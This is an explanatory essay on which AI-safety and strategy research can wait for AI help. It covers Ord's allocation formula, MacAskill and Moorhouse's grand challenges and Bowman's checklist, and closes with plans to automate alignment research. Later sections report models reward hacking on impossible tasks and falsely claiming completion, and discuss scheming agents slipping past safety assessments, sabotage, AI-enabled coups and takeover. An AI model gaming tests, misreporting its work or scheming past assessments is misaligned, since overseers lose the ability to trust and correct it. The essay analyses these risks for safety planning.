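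Suppose 32 researchers have three equally important topics to cover, with *p* at 0%, 50% and 90%. The formula assigns 20, 10 and 2 people to the topics, respectively. If the third topic were five times as important as each of the others, it would assign 16, 8 and 8.

This is why Ord treats phase as a weight and not a filter. A filter would remove the late topics, or leave them only the low-effort first attempt that the memo recommends. Assigning two of the 32 people to a topic may be close to that, but assigning ten certainly isn't. The presumption against late questions could still be a useful habit for a researcher who would otherwise forget about timing, but a funder who applied it strictly to all 32 people would leave the second topic badly understaffed.

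The formula gives totals for the whole field. If 15 people already work on a topic whose share is 10, the next recruit should work on something else, however well the topic scores. Someone choosing a career needs to know both *p* and how many people already work on each topic.

The result also depends on the assumption about returns. Cotton-Barratt has argued elsewhere that logarithmic returns are a good starting point for fields where research is a core activity, but doubts that they fit cases where people understand the available measures well and care mainly about their direct effects. Suppose that an extra unit of work is worth 1/*x*ⁿ, where *n* = 1 is the logarithmic case. A topic with a *p* of 90% should then get 0.1^(1/n) as much work as an equally important topic that will get no help. This fraction is about a third if *n* is 2, and a hundredth if *n* is one half. Without diminishing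 returns, everybody should work on the topic with the highest *w* × (1 − *p*).

### Worlds without help

Cotton-Barratt accepted Ord's arithmetic but disliked treating the prospect of AI help as a discount on the value of a topic. Work on a late topic matters mainly in worlds where the help fails to arrive, so he thought researchers should picture those worlds and ask what would be useful in them and how much difference they could make. He expected such worlds to go significantly worse than the others, but effort could achieve either more or less in them.

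The formula can take account of this. Let *a* be how much the work achieves in worlds without help, relative to the usual estimate, and leave the estimate for the other worlds alone:

M = (1 − p) × a + p / k

With *p* at 90% and *k* at 100, M is 0.31 if *a* is 3, and 0.04 if *a* is 0.3. Either value of *a* seems possible. If there is no AI adviser, a short paper by the only person who has thought about a problem might be very influential. But if the help is missing because one company has raced ahead and isn't listening to anyone, the paper may achieve nothing. Cotton-Barratt said he was unsure whether *a* was high or low on balance. He also suggested that people might have more influence over whether the help arrives, in which case the best response to a low *p* could be to raise it.

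Cotton-Barratt also disagreed about the size of *p*, which Ord had said would be hard to get to 90% or above. He thought that a technological singularity would bring enormous progress in many directions at once, and that some of the things people will eventually want to do are far harder than others. People might not get the good advice as soon as it became feasible, but they probably would by the time it was very easy to get, which could still be well before the hardest projects began. Similarly, he argued, people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that there would be much more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anybody went to the Moon.

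The comparison is partly fair. The Outer Space Treaty, which stops countries from claiming the Moon, dates from 1967, two years before the first crewed landing. But the United States had announced in 1961 that it planned to land people there, and people could watch the rockets launch. An AI company can make a lot of progress before outsiders know.

Ord replied that Cotton-Barratt was right in principle about picturing the worlds without AI help. He thought this fairly easy to do within a project, since a researcher can imagine that no advanced AI advice will come in time, but harder when choosing between projects. He did not change his position on the 90%, and gave three ways the help could fail. People outside the companies might not have access to the tools. They might need the answers earlier than they expected, for example because an idea takes time to win acceptance. And AI might become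 very good at engineering well before it became good at conceptual and philosophical work.

If these three failures were independent, a 90% chance of avoiding each would give a *p* of 73%. For *p* to exceed 90%, the chance of avoiding each would have to be about 97%. The failures are probably not independent, and Cotton-Barratt's singularity might remove most of them at once, so the true *p* could be higher than this multiplication gives. Even so, a *p* of 99% requires a lot of confidence about several separate things. Evidence from late 2026 gives some support to two of Ord's worries. Anthropic offers one of its newest models only to vetted organizations, and METR found that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

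The disagreement matters most for topics where *p* is already high. Raising *p* from 50% to 60% lowers M by about a fifth, but raising it from 90% to 99% lowers M by more than four-fifths. Neither man offered data on *p*. The right value surely differs between topics, and a single figure for everything "late" would hide those differences. *p* should be higher for a technical question that many companies will want answered than for a philosophical one that few people will pay for.

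Cotton-Barratt attributed part of his disagreement with Ord to their different starting points. He treats timely AI help as the default and then considers departures from it, because he thinks tools for strategic thinking are an obvious thing to build and will be in demand. Ord does not give that scenario special weight. Cotton-Barratt still proposed committing only part of the field's portfolio to it. The two might therefore recommend fairly similar portfolios, with Ord leaving more people on the late topics.

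### Deferral at Google DeepMind

At least one AI company has used related reasoning to decide what its safety research should cover. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, concentrates on misuse and misalignment and leaves some risks for later. The researchers expect progress to be roughly continuous, with no sudden jumps in general capabilities as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. If they are right, the company should be able to see a dangerous capability coming and prepare for it, so it doesn't need to work today on risks that only much more advanced systems would pose.

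This is closer to Ord's argument from nearsightedness than to the memo's argument from multiplied labour. Google DeepMind can wait because it expects to know more later, and it could defend the policy even if AI never did any safety research. But the policy needs the warning to come early enough, and continuity alone doesn't guarantee that. If AI speeds up the research, progress can be smooth relative to inputs and still be very fast in calendar time. Suppose a capability becomes dangerous once inputs have grown fourfold from the first warning sign, and the defence takes a year to prepare. If inputs double every year, the company has two years and can finish a year early. If they double every three months, it has only six months, and the defence will be six months late.

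## Work that cannot wait

In the last of those cases, Google DeepMind's defence is late because it takes longer to prepare than the warning lasts. That is one reason to start on a problem before AI can help with it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, discusses others. The paper argues against an "all or nothing" view of superintelligence, on which people either fail to align it and lose control for good, or succeed and let it solve their other problems. If that view were right, alignment would be the only problem people needed to prepare for today.

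MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems. If AI will soon transform drug discovery, somebody who searches for new drugs by hand makes a difference only until it does. But they think many problems are different. Most of the tests below come from their paper, though the third owes more to *Which questions can’t we punt?*. A problem should stay in the present phase if it meets at least one of them:

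1. The problem arrives before the help does.
2. The work has a long lead time, meaning that it takes years however much thinking is available, because people have to build, test or win agreement.
3. The research needs many steps in sequence.
4. An early choice will lock in the outcome, so that people find it very hard to reverse later.

Meeting a test shows only that delaying the work has a downside. The work may still be too difficult or too unimportant to be worth doing.

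### The grand challenges

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing AI research. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the total research effort of AI systems could grow at least 25-fold a year, based on yearly increases of tenfold in efficiency and 2.5-fold in the computing power used to run the systems. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. In their model, a roughly thousandfold rise in total research effort over ten years would produce a century's worth of technological progress. They multiply this requirement by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, and their conservative projection is still a thousand times higher.

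The tenfold allowance is a guess, and the projection starts only once AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, which the systems of late 2026 can't do. But the projection could be badly wrong and still imply very fast change.

To illustrate this, the paper compresses the years from 1925 to 2025 into a decade. The Manhattan Project takes three months, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People think no faster, as though everyone were awake for an hour and forty minutes a day. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations over Cuba, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

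MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how it is handled would significantly affect the value of present and future life. The last column of the table gives their main reason for not leaving each challenge to superintelligence.

| Challenge | What could happen | Why waiting may fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Misaligned systems behave well until they can seize control | Arrives early |
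| Destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, swarms of insect-sized drones, much larger nuclear arsenals | Arrives early |
| Concentration of power | A leader with an automated army no longer needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials | Arrives early, and chances to prevent it disappear |
| Lock-in of values | A regime uses loyal AI or unbreakable commitments to perpetuate itself | Chances to prevent it disappear |
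| AI agents and digital minds | Companies own vast numbers of AI systems that may be conscious | Early rules may stick |
| Space | One country or company takes most of the resources beyond Earth | Early rules may stick |
| Competitive pressure | Reckless countries outgrow careful ones, which then lower their standards | Chances to prevent it disappear |
| Damage to public reasoning | AI spreads persuasive falsehoods, or people grow so wary that they ignore good arguments too | Arrives early |

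The list also includes problems that nobody has thought of yet, and abundance, since people could fail to share new wealth or use it well.

Headings such as "destructive technologies" are too broad to sort by. MacAskill and Moorhouse count destructive technologies among the challenges that may come early, but they would leave most preparation for nanotechnology until later, because they expect it late in the intelligence explosion. They still want a few people to become experts in it.

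A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum put the chance of an AI takeover at around 90% if superintelligence is built, and concluded that the other challenges would hardly ever come up. Moorhouse replied that, other things being equal, someone who puts the chance at 60% should consider work against takeover 60 times as important as someone who puts it at 1% does, but should still consider work on the other challenges about 0.4 times (40/99) as important. At the critic's 90%, the multiple for the other challenges falls to about 0.1. The critic can therefore justify caring much less about them than a reader who is worried about takeover but not nearly sure of it.

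### Problems that arrive first

The first test is whether a problem will become serious before AI can help the people who have to deal with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI systems may be able to disrupt a society's collective reasoning before anyone can use AI to govern those systems competently.

Another concern is that a small group could seize power during an intelligence explosion, using AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company. The group would then control the more capable systems that followed, so nobody else could use them to restore the balance of power.

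MacAskill and Moorhouse add that this danger probably comes before an AI takeover, because it is easier for AI to seize power on behalf of willing people who already have some. That is plausible, but a coup could become possible before an AI takeover and still come after good AI help. Whether the danger meets the test depends on whether AI gains the abilities needed for a coup before those needed for good help, and we can't infer that order from coups being easier than takeovers.

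### Lead times

Governments have to negotiate treaties, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that superintelligence would necessarily make this much faster. Terms of office last for years, so voters and boards may choose the people in charge of an intelligence explosion well before it starts. Officials also need time to learn, and those who first take the idea seriously when the explosion is under way may never catch up.

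RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, which describes work at the think tank's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, reports a common finding that people must develop tools and plans for a crisis long before it arrives. A commenter on the memo made a related point about its scope, arguing that AI strategy is unusually well suited to deferral because it consists almost entirely of thinking, whereas other preparation depends on things that thinking can't supply. The commenter's main example was monitoring and defence against biological threats.

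Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government wants a network to detect new pathogens. It would take four years to build without AI help, and the threat comes in year five. AI help becomes available in year three and halves whatever time remains. If *W* is the number of years of work, *H* the year in which help arrives and *s* the speed-up, then (as long as *W* is greater than *H*) the finishing dates are

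start now: H + (W − H) / s = 3 + 1/2 = 3.5

wait for help: H + W / s = 3 + 4/2 = 5

Work that starts now finishes a year and a half before the threat, while delayed work finishes in the year of the threat, with no margin for a late delivery or a failed test. A government that wanted one year of margin would have to begin within the first year.

The next table changes the assumptions about the help and leaves the threat in year five.

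| Help arrives | Speed-up | Finish if work starts now | Finish if the government waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2 times | Year 3 | Year 4 |
| Year 3 | 2 times | Year 3.5 | Year 5 |
| Year 3 | 4 times | Year 3.25 | Year 4 |
| Year 4 | 2 times | Year 4 | Year 6 |

If help arrives a year late, the government that waited misses the deadline by a year, while the one that started immediately finishes without help. Waiting works if help is early or very strong, but it leaves less margin.

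Even a halving may be too optimistic. If construction and testing take two of the four years, AI could halve the total only by reducing the thinking time to zero. If they take three years, a government that waits until year three can't finish before year six, however clever the AI is. Someone applying this test should first consider how much of a project is thinking, and then how good AI will be.

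MacAskill and Moorhouse's own argument for fast progress weakens the test somewhat. They expect AI researchers to replace some experiments with simulations, reuse old data, and put enormous effort into choosing and designing the remaining experiments. Robots could eventually run many of these in parallel. Lead times estimated from today's projects may therefore be too long. The time savings should be larger for laboratory research than for getting planning permission or gaining another government's trust.

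Nearsightedness still counts against starting early, since the builders might buy sensors that are bad at detecting the pathogen that eventually appears. They could begin with the parts that almost any version of the network would need, such as legal permission, agreements with hospitals and trained staff, and choose some of the equipment later. RAND's researchers are also looking for "no regret" investments, which benefit a society whether or not the new danger materializes. Pathogen monitoring is a good candidate, since natural outbreaks will happen anyway.

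### Research in sequence

Research can be slow even if nobody has to build anything, because of what Ord called serial depth. If a question takes eight six-month steps that must be done in order, answering it takes four years, whether one team works on it or a hundred.

Total research capacity, the labour scheme's measure, is a poor guide to questions of this kind. A hundredfold increase could mean a hundred times as many researchers working at the old speed, in which case the eight steps still take four years. But AI systems can also think faster than people. If the steps are pure thought, a system that works ten times as fast finishes them in less than five months. If each step includes three months of waiting for an experiment, the same system needs at least two years. The test therefore gives a strong reason to start early if AI help comes as extra workers, a weaker one if it comes as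 speed, and a stronger one again if each step depends on the physical world.

The memo proposes starting now on the question of how beings of vastly different sizes and abilities can relate to each other in healthy ways. According to the memo, the answer may not matter until late in the transition, but reaching it could take new theory and "a lot of serial time". The case for starting now is fairly weak if AI becomes good at devising concepts, since nothing about the question seems to need experiments. The case is much stronger if people will have to do the conceptual work themselves for many years. METR found that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which gives the second possibility some support but doesn't indicate how long the weakness will last.

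### Choices that stick

Some choices last because they become precedents, and anyone who later has a better idea must persuade everyone who has adapted to the old one. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of autonomous weapons, where the norms governments are setting now could affect how many drones they build later. They also note that early decisions about technical protocols and legal liability still shape the internet.

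Other choices exist only while people don't know who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China agreeing in advance to share power and benefits, whichever of them develops superintelligence first. To see why the timing matters, suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning everything and China has a 20% chance. Suppose also that each country values a share *x* of the world's future resources at √*x*, so each addition to its share is worth less to it than the one before. They could instead agree to split the resources 80:20.

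| | No agreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| United States, before the race | 0.80 | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 |
| China, before the race | 0.20 | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 |
| United States, after winning | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Both countries gain by agreeing to share before the race. Once the United States has won, it would lose something by sharing, so it no longer has a selfish reason to agree. But the winner would also have a reason to break an agreement it had already made. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that credible promises to keep such an agreement are very hard to make, and suggest that AI could help. If that help arrives only after the likely winner is obvious, it will be too late to reach an agreement.

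Lock-in is a reason to act early only if people can tell a better choice from a worse one. Otherwise they may lock in a mistake. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that major new laws and institutions should expire unless renewed, especially those governing AI rights and the use of space. He gives 20 years as a natural period, which could be far too long if a decade brings a century of change. He also mentions having laws expire after a certain amount of computation instead.

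### Two lists for the world after AGI

People who accept all four tests can still disagree about what meets them. MacAskill's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* summarizes the projects from that essay that he considers high priorities, leaving aside AI takeover and engineered pandemics:

- preventing autocracy after AGI
- governing the projects that build superintelligence
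- governing deep space
- deciding what character AI should have
- deciding what rights it should have
- improving AI for reasoning and coordination

*Which questions can't we punt?* recommends that researchers postpone more of the questions in areas such as space governance, AI welfare, coups that require strong AI, and law for superintelligence.

MacAskill and Vaintrob are colleagues at Forethought, and Hadshar, who co-wrote the memo with Vaintrob, has also written with MacAskill about how to govern a project to build superintelligence. The two sides differ partly because they had different aims. MacAskill was looking for anything that could improve the long-run future if humanity survives, and warns that many of his ideas may be misguided or harmful. Vaintrob and the memo's other co-authors were deciding what a limited number of strategy researchers should do in the next few years. The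 two sides agree about character, at least for near-term systems, since the memo's list of timely questions includes how those systems should behave.

### Space

MacAskill gives two reasons why the rules for space matter. First, Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a country or company that seized resources elsewhere in the solar system could outgrow the others without attacking them. Second, nearly all the resources anyone could ever use lie beyond the solar system. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that sending a one-kilogram probe to each of 10 billion galaxies at 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. They also think settled star systems would be easy to defend, so whoever arrived first might keep them indefinitely.

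None of this shows that the work is urgent, so *How to Make the Future Better* appeals to the fourth test. It expected governments to make major new agreements about space by around 2027, and noted that the last significant one had stood effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years. It suggests adding a clause that makes travel beyond the solar system, or claims to resources there, conditional on international agreement. Few people care about the subject yet, so the clause might meet little resistance.

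Hadshar, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think that dividing up galaxies, and enforcing the division, will naturally come after the early period, by which time people will have much better AI advice. They would still allow some work on concepts and coalitions, and on what might happen in the middle of the transition.

MacAskill concedes much of this. He expects decision-makers to take large-scale settlement seriously only deep into an intelligence explosion, perhaps a few years before settlement begins. He also hasn't decided how to divide the resources. One of his main proposals itself defers the question, by delaying settlement so that people can first use superintelligence to think about it. But someone has to keep settlement from beginning before that thinking is done, and the memo gives this less attention.

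The remaining disagreement is about how much today's legal wording will matter. The Outer Space Treaty's long life is weaker evidence that wording matters than it looks, because governments can do more or less what they like while a text stays unchanged. MacAskill says it is unclear which private uses of space resources would violate the treaty, and that the United States takes a very permissive view of extraction. It would help to know whether governments are negotiating a new agreement, and whether earlier treaties about remote places restrained anyone once those places became valuable. If negotiations are open, a few lawyers should probably work on the clause now, but a scheme for allocating star systems could wait either way.

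According to Forethought's newer list of suggestions, *Concrete projects to prepare for superintelligence*, the organization is working on space governance, so it has not postponed the whole field.

### AI welfare and rights

The dispute over AI welfare, meaning how well things go for AI systems themselves, concerns only some of the work. The memo would postpone questions such as which software set-ups are good for an AI's welfare and exactly how companies should respond when a system reports on its own condition. It would keep work on cheap precautions, what the public will come to believe, and which early decisions might be hard to undo. The memo assumes that there won't be large numbers of digital moral patients (AI systems whose interests matter for their own sake) in the very near future.

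MacAskill argues that work on the treatment of digital beings is urgent because early mistakes could become locked in. He expects most future beings to be digital, so a lasting mistake would affect most of those who ever live. He also thinks governments will soon give AI systems some rights for ordinary commercial reasons, such as the right to make contracts, which corporations already have. Meanwhile, companies will have an incentive to train systems not to ask for more rights, and people who benefit from owning AI will get used to owning it. In his project list, MacAskill warns that the first legal decisions could set a precedent for how AI systems are treated later.

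A commenter on the memo agreed that the detailed questions could wait but thought other AI welfare work was much more worth doing now. The commenter thought the best reason to do it was to avoid locking in bad norms or, more ambitiously, to set good ones that require little sacrifice. The commenter accepted the memo's method but concluded that more of the field meets the fourth test. The memo already allows for work on questions about decisions that are hard to reverse, so the disagreement is mainly over how many people should work on them.

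The first test is hard to apply here because there is no agreed way to find out whether a system is conscious. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect companies to build vast numbers of systems without anyone knowing whether they are conscious. Digital moral patients could therefore arrive without anyone recognizing them, and there may never be clear evidence against the assumption that they are still some way off. This favours precautions that would waste little if the assumption turns out to be true.

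The case for early work on digital rights doesn't favour granting AIs extensive rights quickly. Under a rule of one vote for each copy of an AI, whichever systems copied themselves fastest would win elections. Economic rights could reduce an AI's incentive to seize power by giving it legitimate ways to pursue its goals, but they could also give a dangerous system more resources. MacAskill thinks lock-in is more likely for space than for digital rights, but he expects public interest in digital rights to rise sooner, which would give early work on them a larger audience.

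Evidence about whether early norms last would help most in deciding how much of this work can wait. Researchers could study how the legal status of corporations and animals changed after lawmakers first defined it, and watch whether companies' early policies on AI welfare survive once they become expensive. If companies and legislatures revise these rules easily, most of the work can wait, but if the first rules last for decades, the people who write them will need advice before AI can give it.

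### Coups

Preventing autocracy comes first on MacAskill's list. His longer essay draws on an analysis by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, which identifies three dangers. AI systems could be loyal to a leader instead of an institution, they could have secret loyalties, or a small group could have sole access to the systems most useful for a coup. A dictator with an automated army and bureaucracy might no longer need soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders.

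Hadshar appears on both sides of this dispute, but the positions are compatible. In their memo, she, Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob see relatively little case for directly addressing coups that would be possible only with strong AI. They think nearer-term coups could be important, and would also support building coalitions against later ones and studying how early precedents might affect them.

Many of MacAskill's proposals would guard against both kinds of coup. He would require AI to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone seize power. He would also have the government buy military AI from several suppliers and have more than one branch oversee it. Contracts with several suppliers probably take years to arrange, so they meet the second test as well. Starting now on a defence against a particular kind of superintelligent army is harder to justify, since nobody knows what such an army would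 be like.

The most useful finding would be how capable AI must be before a small group can seize power without other people's cooperation. If AI reaches that level before it is much good at strategic research, coups meet the first test and, by the memo's own reasoning, would get higher priority. The memo lists the size of the early coup risk among its open questions, so both sides have reason to support the same study. It could begin by listing the tasks that soldiers and officials do during a coup and identifying which of them AI can already perform.

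Coups also meet the fourth test for a reason that doesn't depend on the exact date. Almost everyone in a democracy would now oppose letting one person take complete control. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that this agreement will weaken as it becomes clear who stands to gain. Restrictions that are easy to pass now may then face opposition from the people they are meant to restrain.

### Law for superintelligence

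Hadshar, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt would put off designing a legal system for humans and superintelligent agents to share, partly because today's kind of law may not matter in that world and humans may not coexist with such agents at all. It would still be timely to study what legal systems do now and which other institutions could do it.

MacAskill is mostly concerned with laws for an earlier period. If one project builds superintelligence and gains a decisive advantage, its governing board could become something close to a world government. Rules for that board have to exist before the project succeeds, and preferably before it begins, because afterwards the board may have no reason to accept them. Writing these rules meets the first and fourth tests, and the memo's objection to designing laws for a distant and unfamiliar society doesn't apply to it.

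Agreements between countries also take years to put in place. MacAskill's model for such an agreement is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, and the temporary terms made it easier for other countries to join. Five years later they started negotiating definitive agreements, which took another four years to come into force.

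One case is weak evidence, and a satellite network is far less threatening than superintelligence. But nine years is longer than the memo's rough guess of five for the whole early period. If an agreement about superintelligence took as long, even one started today would still be on its interim terms when the period ended. People who want some rules in place by then should probably focus on the interim terms and include a date for renegotiating them. They can leave much of the definitive agreement to later negotiators, who will know more and have better advice.

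## Work that makes AI help available and trustworthy

Later negotiators will have better advice only if somebody has built AI systems that can give it, and if people can tell good advice from bad. The memo on deferral makes an exception for work on these two problems. Most phase frameworks go further and give such work a separate phase, after AI becomes able to do research and before it becomes superintelligent. In these frameworks, the AI help is mainly for alignment research, because people can't safely hand over much else to systems that may not act as intended.

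In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains the urgency with two feedback loops. Better AI speeds up both the research that makes AI more capable and the research that makes it safe. If the capability loop starts while safety still depends on a few slow human researchers, they will probably run out of time.

Carlsmith therefore proposes an intermediate target, which he calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). This is AI that safely does all the thinking in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building it should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. People might manage to build it even if they couldn't align a superintelligence by themselves, and it could then help them with the rest.

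The plan needs a period in which AI is good enough to make people much safer but can't yet overpower them. In his earlier essay *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith calls this a "sweet spot". He isn't sure people will get to use one, especially for long.

### Bowman's checklist

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, listed what Anthropic, or a developer in a similar position, would have to accomplish for broadly superhuman AI to go well. The list was his personal view, and he thought most people at the company would disagree with at least a few major points.

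Bowman's dividing line is transformative AI, roughly meaning AI that could replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research. The first of his three "chapters", Preparation, lasts until the best models reach that line. In the second, "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", models have started to cross the line but aren't yet dramatically superhuman in most fields. The third begins once they are broadly superhuman. Bowman takes his list of goals more seriously than the division into chapters.

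He expects most of the work to fall in the first chapter, though much of it pays off only later. The main items that have to be ready are:

- Access to leading models. Bowman calls staying close to the frontier perhaps the top priority, subject to possibly very demanding safety constraints, because a company that falls behind loses most of its chance to contribute.
- Alignment that is good enough for early transformative AI. It needn't be perfect, since people won't yet trust these systems with the very highest-stakes decisions and will probably catch misbehaviour before it becomes a global catastrophe.
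- Safeguards that would prevent serious harm even if a system were trying to cause it. Staff can test them by deliberately building toy misaligned systems that try to get past them.
- Security strong enough to stop all but the most sophisticated state attackers from stealing a model.
- Safety cases, which are reports giving evidence that a system is safe in certain circumstances. Tests for each level of danger should exist by the time models reach the level before it.
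- Respected outside organizations that can judge those safety cases. Anthropic can do little to create them, because they have to be free of conflicts of interest with the companies they judge.

Bowman also proposes a test for the company's safety policy. Suppose another developer adopted the policy and put someone in charge who thought most worries about AGI were nonsense. If the policy were well written, that developer would still behave safely, or at least fail in a way that everyone could see.

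In the second chapter, the main task for AI systems is to work out how to align systems substantially smarter than themselves. Bowman wants this problem fully solved before the chapter ends, or else a nearly as difficult substitute such as corrigibility, meaning that a system reliably accepts correction. Automated researchers at about human level would do much of the research, and people would have to follow it closely enough to judge its progress confidently for themselves. People would also run tests almost constantly, defend the models against the best-equipped governments, and decide who may use them.

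The third chapter has no checklist. Bowman thinks that by then AI will do any remaining safety research better than people can, and that a developer is unlikely to recover from a major error. He hopes companies will help pass the remaining decisions to institutions with the democratic legitimacy and wisdom to make them.

This makes a lot depend on the end of the second chapter, which Bowman warns may come abruptly. A commenter on the forum copy of *The Checklist* proposed a different way to end it. The developer would aim for AI systems that people could trust at least as much as well-regarded humans, in judgment as well as alignment. It would also try to secure more than three years before it had to build substantially superhuman AI to remain competitive, so that the trusted systems had time to work on the harder problem. This standard is demanding, though, because the systems would also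 have to be competent at philosophy and make an honest effort on questions whose answers nobody can check.

Two years later, the first two chapters overlap. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's AI research, by the company's own count, and Anthropic restricts access to one of its newest models, as Bowman had suggested for the second chapter. But no system can yet replace people in every remote job, and some of the preparation is unfinished. Bowman named reward hacking, in which a model cheats on whatever measures its performance, as a key challenge. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed such tasks in 29% of samples. These tasks could not be completed honestly, so the rates will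 be lower in ordinary work, but some research problems also turn out to have no solution.

Expectations have also fallen, and a post on Anthropic's alignment blog calls it unlikely that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely that they will know if they do. If that is right, companies will have to get research from AI systems they can't confirm are trustworthy. They could refuse to rely on those systems and lose most of the benefit, or rely on them and risk sabotage that nobody notices.

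### Before and after research speeds up

Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) divides AI development into the periods before and after AI meaningfully speeds up AI software research. In the first period, a hypothetical responsible developer builds more capable systems quickly and spends most of its safety resources on preparation, mainly warning others about the risks and getting ready to obtain safety research from AI and to implement extreme security. In the second, the developer tries to develop trustworthy AI that makes its human researchers obsolete, though a long, coordinated pause would also be acceptable.

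Clymer and Bowman both want the careful developer to keep up with the leaders, since it can only get help from models it has. That advice is disputed because following it may also bring the dangerous phase closer.

Carlsmith divides this work by how people can evaluate the research. In some fields, they can check whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, there may be no single number, but experiments and mathematics expose bad ideas. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can evaluate a result only by thinking and arguing about it before they have to rely on it.

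A lot of alignment research is normal science in this sense, and in some respects an easy kind, because researchers can inspect a model's internals and run experiments at the speed of computers, while biologists have to wait for cells to grow. Other alignment research is conceptual, such as identifying new threats and deciding on an overall strategy. Carlsmith would automate the experimental work first, then use a great deal of that automated work to find out how far people can trust AI with the conceptual work.

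He suggests several experiments of this kind. Developers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other specialties could reproduce them with the model's help. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and give AI assistance to readers who had missed them. They could also train a model on easy problems and check its work on medium ones, which would give some evidence about its work on hard problems that nobody can check.

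The plan is less circular than it sounds. Engineers can build an AI that does physics without doing much physics themselves, and Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can build an alignment MVP without major conceptual advances. He is less confident that there will be enough time and money. Even with excellent automated researchers, a developer could fail by giving them too little computing power or by starting them in the middle of an intelligence explosion.

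A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* doubted that alignment research could keep pace with capabilities research. Companies can retry after a failed training run, and they can ultimately judge capabilities research by revenue, or by how many chips and how much electricity the economy produces. They can judge alignment only through human opinion, which may be wrong. Capabilities research may therefore be inherently easier to automate, however much effort people put into automating alignment research. This applies less to the experimental research Carlsmith discusses, which has some objective feedback, but people still have to decide what the experiments imply about a system that nobody has risked deploying.

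### The delegation loop

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, describe a simplified version of these plans. They number successive generations of AI agents, so that agent N helps people prepare for agent N+1. An agent is scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. The loop works as follows:

1. People begin with an agent that they have good reason to think isn't scheming.
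2. Many copies of agent N work with human researchers on how to align agent N+1. They run experiments, design tests and look for ways to make the new system misbehave.
3. The researchers combine the results into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that agent N+1 isn't scheming. If agent N+1 will do alignment research as well, the assessment also has to cover whether people will be able to judge that research.
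4. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys agent N+1 and adds it to the research staff.
5. The loop starts again, and people delegate a larger share of the work.

In early rounds, people choose the goals and write the assessment, while agents improve scores on measures people designed. In later rounds, agents invent the measures, propose new lines of research and draft the assessment. The human role then resembles that of a funding body reading the results of a grant. Carlsmith points out that expert-level automated research doesn't have to mean a complete handover. People could let the research run and intervene only when they find a problem.

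The loop relies on small steps, so that agent N is clever enough to study agent N+1. But small steps also mean many assessments. Suppose each assessment has a 2% chance of wrongly passing a scheming agent, and suppose these chances are independent. The probability of ten rounds without such a mistake is

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

At 5% per round it is about 0.60. Assuming independence is probably too optimistic, because a scheming agent that passed one assessment would help produce the next.

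### Errors that pass review

Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that the loop could fail because a developer with honest agents relies on a convincing but wrong assessment. They set aside cases where an agent sabotages the research or nobody finds a way to align the next agent. In the second case, the developer at least knows that it has failed and can stop.

Their argument starts from what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Every safety assessment involves two such tasks.

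A developer can't test whether a powerful system is trustworthy by releasing it into a situation where it could do serious harm. Researchers have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the powerful system.

The other is combining pieces of evidence that may share a weakness. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest agent N+1 isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let the chance of scheming be 50% before anyone reads the papers, and let each paper halve the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them bring the chance down to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers show nothing. The chance of scheming is then

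0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

or about 50 times as high. Another hundred papers based on the same theory couldn't bring it below 5%, although every one of them might be sound on its own terms.

Human researchers make these mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the mistakes may be harder to find in AI research:

- Training rewards work that human judges approve of, so the errors that remain are the ones judges tend to miss.
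- AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is taking a test.
- Copies of one model share training and blind spots, so their errors are more likely to coincide.
- Agents produce far more research, which gives reviewers less time for each result and more hidden connections to find.
- An argument about superintelligence may use concepts that no human can follow.

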